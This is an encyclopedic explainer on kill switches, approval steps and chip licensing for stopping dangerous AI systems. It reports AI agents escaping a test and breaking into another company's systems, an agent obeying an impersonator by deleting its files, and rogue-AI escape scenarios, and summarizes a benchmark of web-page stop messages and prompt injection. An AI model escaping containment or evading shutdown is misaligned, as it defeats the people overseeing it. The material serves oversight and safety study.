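# Single Points of Human Control over Dangerous AI: Kill Switches, Gatekeepers and Human Approval

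## What is a single point of human control over AI?

A single point of human control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an arrangement in which safety depends on the decision of one person or body, called the single controller. That controller may be an engineer on call, a company's management, a government department or an ordinary user who has to click "approve". The control usually takes the form of a kill switch, a gatekeeper or a human approval step. Railways, factories and chemical plants have needed ways to halt dangerous machinery since the nineteenth century, and much of the vocabulary for these controls comes from those industries.

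### Kill switches, gatekeepers and approval steps

A kill switch is a mechanism by which a person or body can quickly stop an AI system or cut off what it needs to run. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares it to the shutdown systems that halt refineries when conditions turn hazardous. For a model on one company's servers, the switch can be as crude as cutting the power or the network connection. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, on shutting down a single site: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thought doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible.

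A gatekeeper is a person or body who must give permission before anyone releases an AI system, gains access to it or lets it out of confinement. The AI company Anthropic took this role in June 2026. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the company gave Claude Mythos 5, a model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got the same model with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

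An approval step puts a human in the loop, meaning that the system is not allowed to take certain actions until a person approves them. For example, a programming assistant that is about to delete a database shows the command to its user and waits for approval.

Unlike a gatekeeper or an approver, a kill switch works after the system has started and needs someone to act. If the person in charge is asleep, out of reach or undecided, the system keeps running. A gatekeeper or an approver decides beforehand, so the system stays blocked until that person consents. But Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that narrow permissions and approval steps are preventive, and that none of them halts a system already in motion. An organisation with approval steps and no kill switch therefore has no way to stop something it approved by mistake.

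### What "off" could mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. It is stored as a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. The weights do nothing until they are loaded onto specialised chips, which use them to compute the next fragment of a reply from the user's text, add that fragment to the text and repeat. Running a trained model like this is called inference. One copy of a frontier model typically fills several chips, and a company with millions of users runs many copies at once on servers in more than one data centre. Switching off one server stops only the work on that server, and anyone else with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can still run the model.

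An agent is an AI model set up to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. The model still only produces text. When a user asks an agent to send an email, the model writes a request, and an ordinary program that holds the email account carries it out. That program has credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services) and tools such as a web browser or a command line. Perez concludes that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it, whatever the model writes. Someone can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection. In a working product, though, several programs share the job, and several firms may own them. The developer, the firm that deploys the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop a part, but none of them can stop the whole agent alone.

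"Off" therefore has several meanings, and each leaves something running.

| What someone turns off | Who can usually do it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One user's account | The company that offers the model | Every other user's sessions |
| An agent's credentials | The owner of the account or service | The model, and any task the agent has already set going |
| Inference on a company's servers | The company or its cloud provider | Copies of the weights on other people's hardware |
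| Power to a data centre | The data centre's operator | Copies in other data centres |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill still in committee in September, lists stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts and shutting a system down as separate abilities. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an operator can also choose how much to disconnect, from a single chip to an entire data centre, and that broader cuts disrupt more unrelated activity.

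Even a complete halt does not undo what an AI agent has already done. The tasks it scheduled and the instructions it sent remain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, adds that other people and systems may have already acted on the agent's output.

### The chain behind every control

Whichever mechanism a controller holds, it works only if five things happen in order:

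1. Someone, or some instrument, detects the danger.
2. The information reaches the controller.
3. The controller decides to stop the system or refuse it permission.
4. People or devices carry out the command.
5. The harm then stops.

Published accounts cover parts of this chain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that the simple case for an off switch depends on people being able to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within reach and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to know, before they order a shutdown, where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive effective measure is, who controls it and how to verify that it worked. Engineers pay less attention to the third link, perhaps because no device supplies it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, reminded Hall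 that people have to make the decision, possibly without all the facts.

The early steps in stopping a system can fail even when all the equipment works. In November 2014, a toxic gas, methyl mercaptan, escaped at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. High-pressure alarms sounded in the control room, but the operators blamed the pressure on a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes. The release killed four workers. Perez uses the case to show that a stop does nothing until somebody recognises that it is needed.

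A little arithmetic shows what a chain does to reliability. Suppose each link holds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or about 59 percent of the time. Five fairly good links make a control that fails in roughly two emergencies out of five. Perfecting the switch itself, the fourth link, only raises the figure to 0.9⁴, about 66 percent. For the whole chain to reach 90 percent, each link would have to hold about 98 percent of the time.

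The 90 percent is an illustration that nobody has measured, and independence is also an assumption. The chain would hold 90 percent of the time if all the failures fell on the same occasions, but only half the time if no two ever coincided. The links also need not be equally strong. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3 percent of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. With 3 percent at the third link and 90 percent at the rest, the chain would hold about one time in fifty. There is no particular reason to expect the pilots' rate from people in charge of AI systems, but their example shows how little a clear rule and a working control can achieve by themselves.

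Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. After screening, 1,213 incidents remained, and in roughly 80 percent of them the system was not stopped. Where a stop had been possible in principle, somebody could usually have intervened in deepfake and fraud incidents but nobody had clear authority to, while in vehicle and robot incidents the technical means was mostly absent. The 80 percent is not a failure rate for kill switches, because many of these systems had none and the database seldom includes cases where a stop came early enough to prevent harm.

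### Missed stops, false stops and the red button

A controller can make two kinds of error. A missed stop is leaving a dangerous system running or approving a dangerous action. A false stop is stopping a harmless system or refusing a harmless action.

An escalator's stop button is one of the simplest stop controls, and it is subject to both errors. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the machinery caught his clothing. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about a dozen people walked past before anyone called for help. More than twenty minutes passed before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although riders could reach a marked stop button. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator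 caught another person's clothing that summer, the rider in front pressed the button, and WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported only a hand injury. The campaign may have made the difference, though two accidents are too few to prove it.

False stops can also hurt people, since an escalator that halts abruptly can throw its riders. Perez writes that Washington's transit authority once kept its escalators' stop buttons unpublicised because officials feared that pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. The effort to prevent false stops had made necessary stops less likely, and any threshold for stopping an AI system carries the same risk.

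Factories have the most developed version of the red button. *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, requires that a single human action trigger the emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other operation of the machine. It must last until someone deliberately resets it, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The design must also let a person press the button without having to weigh the consequences first.

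That last condition is why the red button works so well, and it is the hardest one to meet with AI. It holds where an unnecessary stop does little harm. In a chemical plant, a sudden halt can cause a runaway reaction or a gas release, so trained operators shut the process down in a set order. ISO does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, and the European Union's machinery rules make a similar exception. A frontier model that hospitals or power companies had come to depend on would be more like a chemical plant than a lathe. Whoever held its kill switch would have to consider the consequences of using it, which takes time and could make them hesitate. European lawmakers have nevertheless adopted the idea for AI. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page on the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, describes a "stop" button or similar procedure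 that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state.

Plans for AI tend to overlook another condition in the ISO standard, which is that an emergency stop must supplement other safeguards and never replace them. A machine tool with a kill switch as its only safeguard would therefore not meet the standard.

### Fail-safe design

The remaining borrowed idea, fail-safe design, deals with broken links. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a system as fail-safe if it enters or stays in a safe state when something in it breaks. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the concept to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century, where a broken wire made the signal show "stop". Railway companies wrote the same logic into their rules for people. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, a driver who ran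 over a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail, had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. European Union law now similarly requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

A control is fail-safe if the AI system stops or stays stopped when a signal, power or a decision is missing. Gatekeepers and approval steps are fail-safe against a missing decision, provided that nothing can proceed without permission. An ordinary kill switch is not fail-safe, because the AI keeps running if the line between the controller and the servers is cut. With a keep-alive signal, a system or chip would instead stop working unless its authorisation was regularly renewed. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require such a signal every minute.

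Stopping a machine does not always make it safe, however. A second Electropedia entry for *fail-safe* (2015) notes that the safe conditions should be defined for each application. In July 2013 firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive of an oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the crew had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

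### Why the question became urgent in 2026

By then, agents had made it more important to stop AI systems quickly. An agent that gets a fact wrong may delete the wrong files, where a chatbot would only misinform its user, and stopping the agent even seconds late may not prevent the damage. Events then made the subject a political issue. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported the proposed legislation within days of that disclosure.

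By September the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had suggested mandatory kill switches. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, took President Trump's remark that "we always have something to stop them" as a hint at such switches. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. They also warn that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

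## Can a powerful AI system be switched off?

The effect of a kill switch depends on where it is applied. Feldgoise and colleagues group kill switches by level, from the buildings and hardware that an AI system needs up to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", a person or organisation with technical control over the switch, which may not be the company that built the model. Like a data centre operator, a network operator can choose how much to shut off, from temporarily blocking one internet address to cutting the connections between a great many.

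### Seven levels of control

The table below applies this scheme to seven levels. The times are rough and are counted from when a prepared owner gives the command.

| Level | Who holds the control | How fast it acts | What else it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The company that offers the model | Seconds to minutes | The user's harmless work | The model and everyone else's sessions |
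| Agent credentials | The owner of each account or service | Seconds, or until a stored permission expires | Other programs that share the credential | The model, and jobs that other services have accepted |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company that sells access | Minutes to hours | Every customer's use of the model | Internal copies, and weights held elsewhere |
| Network | The network's operator, the data centre or the agent's target | Milliseconds to minutes | Other traffic on the same connection | Computation on the machines behind the cut |
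| Server | The data centre's operator or the server's tenant | Seconds | Other programs on the machine | Copies on other servers |
| Data centre | The data centre's operator | Minutes to hours | Every tenant's work | Copies in other data centres |
| Power supply | The data centre's operator or the electricity company | Seconds if backup power goes too, otherwise hours or days | Everything on the circuit, perhaps including nearby homes | Copies elsewhere |

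Switches lower in the table are cruder and cause more collateral damage, and they are not always more reliable. Data centres keep batteries and generators for power cuts, so an electricity company acting alone may black out a neighbourhood and leave the AI running.

Equipment can act much faster than people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, cites the chip company NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its permitted boundary. NVIDIA also offers OpenShell, software that checks each of an agent's actions from outside the agent's process, so that nothing the model writes can alter the check. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule that, according to Scribner, requires staff who receive an alert to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within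 30 minutes. A faster switch makes little difference when a person can take up to half an hour to decide whether to use it.

The right level also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an internet address or restricting access could be enough when a criminal is misusing a commercial model. If an agent has left its test environment without its operator's knowledge, several broader measures may be needed at once, and the owners who take them would have to coordinate.

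### A model on its developer's own servers

An AI system is easiest to stop when it runs only on machines its developer controls. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who spoke of unplugging a cable, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis reach much the same view about AI systems that have not spread beyond data centres in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, so they have no obvious motive to make shutdown look easy.

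Unplugging one server is seldom enough to switch off a model that runs on a large online service. These services use management software that detects when a server fails and starts a replacement, and it responds to an unplugged server in the same way. To keep the model off, the operator must first set the management software to stop starting copies, then refuse new requests and end the sessions in progress. If other cloud companies also sell access to the model, each of them has to do the same.

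A developer also runs copies of its AI system for its own research and testing. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test, so cutting off every paying customer would not have stopped them. A law that only required companies to be able to end public access would not ensure that they could stop incidents like this.

The developer may also be unable to limit a shutdown to the uses it wants to stop. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models in June, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A developer can stop a whole system by cutting its power, but engineers have to build more selective controls before anyone needs them.

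### An agent at work in several companies' systems

Suppose a firm's AI purchasing agent orders 500 laptops, and the supplier's computer accepts the order and queues it for that night. An hour later the firm notices that the agent is misbehaving. It cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees the program exit. At midnight the supplier's computer ships the laptops anyway, because it checked the agent's authority only when it accepted the order.

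Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, analyse a case of this kind and explain why all three signs of a successful stop can mislead:

- In common agent protocols, cancelling a task is a request, which the other side attempts to carry out. A confirmation does not prove that the work has ended.
- When a program exits, that shows only that one program on one machine has finished.
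- Revoking a credential blocks later uses of it. The agent may already have used it to obtain another credential, or to authorise a job that never consults it again.

An AI system is harder to switch off when it delegates work to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, describes an operator terminating a supervising agent while its sub-agents keep running unnoticed. It proposes passing the interruption down from parent to sub-agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* takes a more optimistic view, treating the revocation of one credential as invalidating every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. That design is sound, but it works only if each service checks back with the issuer and someone has kept a record of which credentials derive from which. A single firm can arrange this on its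 own systems, but several firms would need an agreement.

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for such agreements. A central ledger first retires the permission, so that nobody can issue anything new under it. Each service that could still act on the permission then sets up a "fence", a rule that rejects any action depending on that permission. The services report what they had already accepted, and a coordinator checks that every message sent between them has a matching receipt, because two services can each correctly report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. If any report is missing, the outcome is "indeterminate", and the procedure never counts it as a success merely because time has passed.

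In their tests, a late action got through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one run that retired the permission without fences. Fences blocked it in all four runs that used them. The tests were small and involved no real outside companies, and the result would be indeterminate if a service revealed nothing about its queue. The procedure also cannot recall laptops that have already shipped.

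A shutdown can also stop too much. The program that handles the supplier's queue probably serves other customers, and deleting it would cancel their orders too. Zhu and Wang therefore let shared work continue if it has a separate authorisation that is still valid.

Companies already sell simpler switches. Scribner describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. It can be useful inside one company, but it has no obvious way to stop an order in another company's queue.

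The target of an agent's actions can also cut the agent off by closing its own end of the connection. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez notes that OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later. So a defender can sometimes block a harmful agent without finding it, but this protects only that defender.

### Weights that anyone can download

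Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them has a working copy. The developer can delete the original and websites can take down theirs, but the downloaded copies remain. Whoever runs a copy can still switch it off. That is adequate against accidents, since a person whose agent is deleting the wrong files will want to stop it, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the harm to happen.

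Cloud companies have some control over large models, because most people have to rent the hardware to run them and the company can close a customer's account. Smaller models run on a good personal computer, so their users don't depend on a cloud company.

Barnett and colleagues graded the technical readiness of about thirty measures for halting dangerous AI work. They gave "high" to measures that face no technological hurdles and "low" to those that lack even a working prototype. Limiting the open release of dangerous models and inspecting data centres both scored high. The measures that would help after a release scored low: models that run only on particular hardware, models that nobody can retrain for new and dangerous purposes, and restrictions on consumer computers. These were preliminary judgements from 2025, and some of the technology may have improved since. If the grades are roughly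 right, the only dependable control over open weights is a gatekeeper's decision before release, because no kill switch will be available afterwards.

### Stopping an agent through what it reads

An outsider without access to an agent's servers or credentials may still control something it reads. Agents that browse the web read the text of each page they visit, so a website's owner could include text meant to make a harmful agent stop. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to measure how often this works. They revised it in 2026 to cover newer models.

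The researchers gave agents 550 harmful requests of eight kinds, such as collecting personal data or looking for security weaknesses, on seven websites inside a closed test environment. The second page each agent opened contained text meant to stop it, in one of four versions. The first was a blunt command to stop, and the second was a legal notice citing computer-crime statutes. The third was a string of characters that an optimisation program had selected to provoke refusals. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that would lead a model to conclude by itself that its task was illegitimate.

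The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6. Each model powered three agents: an ordinary text agent, one with standing instructions to ignore stop messages in web pages, and one that also processed images. A thirteenth agent used a version of Qwen with its safety training removed.

Some agents refused the request before they reached the text, and the text deserves no credit for those. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated

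halt rate = K / (1 − R),

where K is the share of all trials in which the agent stopped as soon as it met the text, and R is the share in which it had already refused. If 40 percent refuse unprompted and another 30 percent stop at the text, the halt rate is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50 percent.

They also ran the texts against agents doing 250 harmless tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the model.

| Text in the page | Average halt rate, harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
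|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard stopped 98 percent of the image-processing agents on Grok-4.3. Across all four texts, GPT-5.2 agents halted 46 percent of the time and Gemma4 agents only 9 percent. When the operator had told the agents beforehand to ignore such messages, AutoGuard's rate dropped to 16 percent and the plain command's to 8 percent. The legal notice almost never stopped the model without safety training, but AutoGuard stopped it in 39 percent of trials.

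The last column of the table shows the more serious problem, which is the disruption to harmless agents. The command to stop halted nearly half of the harmful agents but also ruined practically all the harmless work, so a site that used it would be almost unusable for harmless agents. AutoGuard was more selective but still reduced harmless agents' successes by almost three quarters. All of these texts reduce missed stops mainly by producing false ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they offer KILLBENCH as a way to measure the problem rather than solve it.

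Their halt rates are also upper limits, because the agent was certain to encounter the text in the test but might never visit the page on the open web. They ran each combination once and recorded whether the agent stopped, but did not check whether it would have succeeded in doing harm.

A deeper problem with this kind of switch is that developers are trying to make agents ignore instructions hidden in web pages, which criminals already use to hijack other people's agents. The better the developers succeed, the less well a stop message of this kind is likely to work. An agent that obeys strangers is also dangerous. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to someone who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop message would therefore need some proof of who sent it, which ordinary text on a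 web page doesn't provide.

### A copy running in an unknown place

A model is hardest to switch off when it is running against its developer's wishes on machines that nobody has identified. Every level in the table of controls requires someone to identify the account, server or building. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the system through its internet address, and hope to find it in a few data centres. They think that finding many copies on personal computers could be "effectively impossible", and are unsure whether anyone could shut such a system down. The search would be narrower for a frontier model than for a small one, because ordinary households do not own the specialised chips that a frontier model needs.

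Defenders could also try to make it harder for a copy they cannot find to rent computers or earn money. Barnett and colleagues propose strict identity checks for this purpose at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work websites. They also want automatic cut-outs in power grids, stock markets and supply chains to keep one failure from spreading.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice if copies of an AI had spread around the world. In his extreme scenario, the AI threatens an imminent catastrophe and can keep running without human maintenance. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and examined three that might have a global reach.

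One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse from such an explosion induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At the peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres are sturdy buildings. The strong part of the pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, some 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations. Vermeer considers the effect on computers unknowable without an actual attack, although the pulses might well bring down electricity grids. People would lose the power and communications they needed to fight back, and other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like a first strike.

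Another option is to shut down the internet, which would hinder the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- The organisations behind the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could turn off its central servers. Nine of the twelve are American. Stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, however, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly.
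- Crews could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, and the undersea cables. There are over a thousand exchange points and some 600 cables. Disabling the ten or twenty largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

Any of these would hurt finance, public safety, industrial control and the armed forces without removing a single copy of the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and they would have to do it without the internet.

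The remaining option is to attack the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete its copies. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, and they would do less damage to infrastructure, but they are highly speculative. A hunter independent enough to beat a rogue AI might also escape human control, while a tightly restricted one might lose. Governments could, however, give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would be limited to whatever machines it could get access to.

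Vermeer told Hall that cutting off an AI worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". This is consistent with his remark that local cut-offs are trivial, because local and worldwide cut-offs differ in what defenders know and how many places they have to reach. He also thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. A kill switch is therefore most useful early, while a system is still in a few known places, but the evidence against the system is also likely to be weakest then.

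His study is preliminary, and his pessimism depends partly on the scenario. An AI that still needed people to repair and cool its chips would have to stay where those people could turn it off. But he assumes only that governments must act fast and alone, and concludes that planning with other countries beforehand would open up better options. RAND has started to rehearse the US response to such a crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four exercises in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

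### Throttling, suspending and falling back

A controller who can only choose between full operation and complete shutdown will often hesitate. Graded shutdown offers steps in between. Throttling limits how many requests a system handles or how much computing power it gets. Restricting removes certain tools, topics or users. Suspending pauses the system so it can resume later, and falling back moves its work to an older or weaker model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to throttle their systems, among other abilities. The filters on Anthropic's public release in June 2026 were a fallback for sensitive requests.

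TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives examples from ordinary companies. If an agent has gradually acquired too many permissions, the switch halts its actions until someone reauthorises them. If an agent is leaking data, the switch isolates it. If a financial agent misroutes payments, the switch removes all its access until staff restore the last working configuration.

A small calculation shows when a partial measure makes sense. Suppose that a system, if it really is dangerous, will do 100 units of harm, and that a full stop prevents all of it but costs 20 units in lost services. Throttling costs 2 units and prevents half the harm. With probability p that the system is dangerous, the expected losses are:

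- leave it running: 100p
- throttle it: 2 + 50p
- stop it: 20

Throttling is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 4 percent, and a full stop is better than throttling once p exceeds 36 percent. Without a throttle, the controller would have to accept the risk until p reached 20 percent. Throttling lets people act on much weaker evidence, but it also raises the threshold for a full stop from 20 to 36 percent. That delay is a mistake if throttling prevents less harm than they assumed, as when slowing down an agent that is about to delete a database only postpones the deletion.

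If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the system, so that a full stop causes a loss of 40 units instead of 20, the controller should wait until p reaches 76 percent. The system is no more dangerous and the switch works as well as before, but it is now rational to use the switch only when the system is very probably dangerous, rather than quite possibly dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to a system yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

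Operators can more easily switch off an AI system that a service depends on if they have an alternative ready. This requires independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsals of the changeover. An older model could serve as the backup, provided it does not share the fault that forced the shutdown. A backup on the same servers will not help if the servers are the problem. Running more copies of a system helps keep a service going through a breakdown, but it also gives operators more to turn off in an emergency.

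Maintaining and using all this costs money. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has operational costs and helps their competitors. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies must therefore decide in advance how they will respond, and said that without the right policies "they have no prayer in a kill switch system."

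## Can an off switch be built into AI chips?

An ordinary kill switch works only if someone is willing to use it and accept the consequences. A chip that needed regular permission to run would instead stop unless someone kept approving it, even if nobody knew where the chip was.

The proposal goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its most immediate aim was to enforce US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which smugglers get around. CNAS proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless the chip had up-to-date firmware (its built-in control software) and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could refuse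 if the owner had obtained the chip illegally.

Many of the parts already exist. The iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS estimated that leading firms could build the rest in 18 months to four years. The hard part is protecting the module from the chip's owner, since most commercial security features are not designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

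### How a chip would check its licence

The authority that issues licences signs each one with a secret number, called a private key. The chip contains a matching public key, which it can use to verify signatures but not to produce them. In the simplest version, the licence has an expiry date, which the chip checks against a clock. This works only if the chip's owner cannot set the clock back.

The design by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, needs no clock, because it counts the chip's work instead:

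1. When the chip powers up, its usage allowance is zero and it can do no work.
2. A security circuit generates a long random number, which the owner sends to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs that number and sends back the result as a licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature. A licence copied from last week or from another chip fails, because it belongs to a different number.
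5. A valid licence adds a fixed amount to the allowance, for example enough for a day's work.
6. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. If it reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the circuit blocks the operations it controls.

The design disables a chip by withholding a renewal, not by sending an "off" command. Petrie's reason is that a command may never reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Withholding a renewal still disables that chip, so the design is fail-safe.

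Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on each chip and give each one a small but essential task, such as routing data. Anyone trying to unlock the chip would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the calculations around them. Each circuit uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100 chip.

A basic licence covers the chip, whatever program it is running. To stop one AI system, the authority would have to know which chips the system was using, or stop renewing licences for many chips at once. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only certain model weights or approved kinds of work, but he leaves that to future research.

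### One minute or thirty days

The authority also has to choose how long a licence lasts. The keep-alive signal that Nitzberg described to Hall would arrive every minute, while a licence for ordinary commercial use might last 30 days. The table compares these two lengths and two in between. It assumes that chips renew at the last moment, that their expiry times are spread evenly, and that the authority revokes a chip's permission at a random moment.

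| Licence length | Longest a revoked chip can run | Average | Chips that stop during a six-hour outage at the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | All |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 25% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.6% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.8% |

If chips need a new licence every minute, a revoked chip stops almost immediately, but an outage of more than a minute at the authority stops every chip. An authority that worked 99.99 percent of the time would still be down for about 53 minutes a year. The licences would also create a lot of traffic. Petrie's calculations assume a million chips with a thousand circuits each. If every circuit needed a new licence each minute, the authority would have to sign about 17 million a second.

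With a 30-day licence, a six-hour outage does almost no harm, and none if owners renew a few days early. But a chip may keep running for up to 30 days after the authority revokes its licence, and for 15 on average. Somebody with 10,000 smuggled chips would get about 150,000 chip-days of computing after being cut off. An AI agent in the middle of a cyberattack would probably finish long before the chips stopped.

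Early renewal offers a better compromise. Suppose a licence lasts T days and the chip renews it whenever r days remain. The chip then survives any outage shorter than r days, and after a revocation it runs for

(T + r) / 2 days on average, and T days at most.

If a chip renews a 30-day licence two days before it expires, a revoked chip keeps running for 16 days on average. A three-day licence renewed every day gives the same protection against a two-day outage, but stops a revoked chip after 2.5 days on average and three at most. A 30-day licence therefore makes sense only if the authority might be unavailable for weeks, or if frequent renewal is impractical.

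The delay cannot be shorter than r, whatever the value of T. A chip receives no renewal during an outage or after a revocation, so it has to react the same way to both. If every chip must keep working through two days without a renewal, every revoked chip will also keep working for at least two more days.

That delay matters less when the owner cooperates, since the authority can tell a law-abiding data centre to switch off. It matters if smugglers have the chips, or if a rogue AI system has taken control of the machines and blocks the message.

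In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that restarts during a network outage stays off even if its last licence had time left. He proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices to deliver new ones if the network fails.

### What companies and lawmakers have done

Petrie's off switch exists only as a design. The systems that companies have deployed since the CNAS report mostly show where a chip is, without shutting it off.

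A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Google already tracked its own AI chips, and that timing could give a rough, country-level location for others.

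NVIDIA introduced a tracking tool in 2025, now called Fleet Intelligence. It was optional at first (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*), and Mujtaba reported that it had no kill switch (*NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*). In November 2026 the company announced that it would require cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026) put the tool's coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre chips (*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Days later the chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

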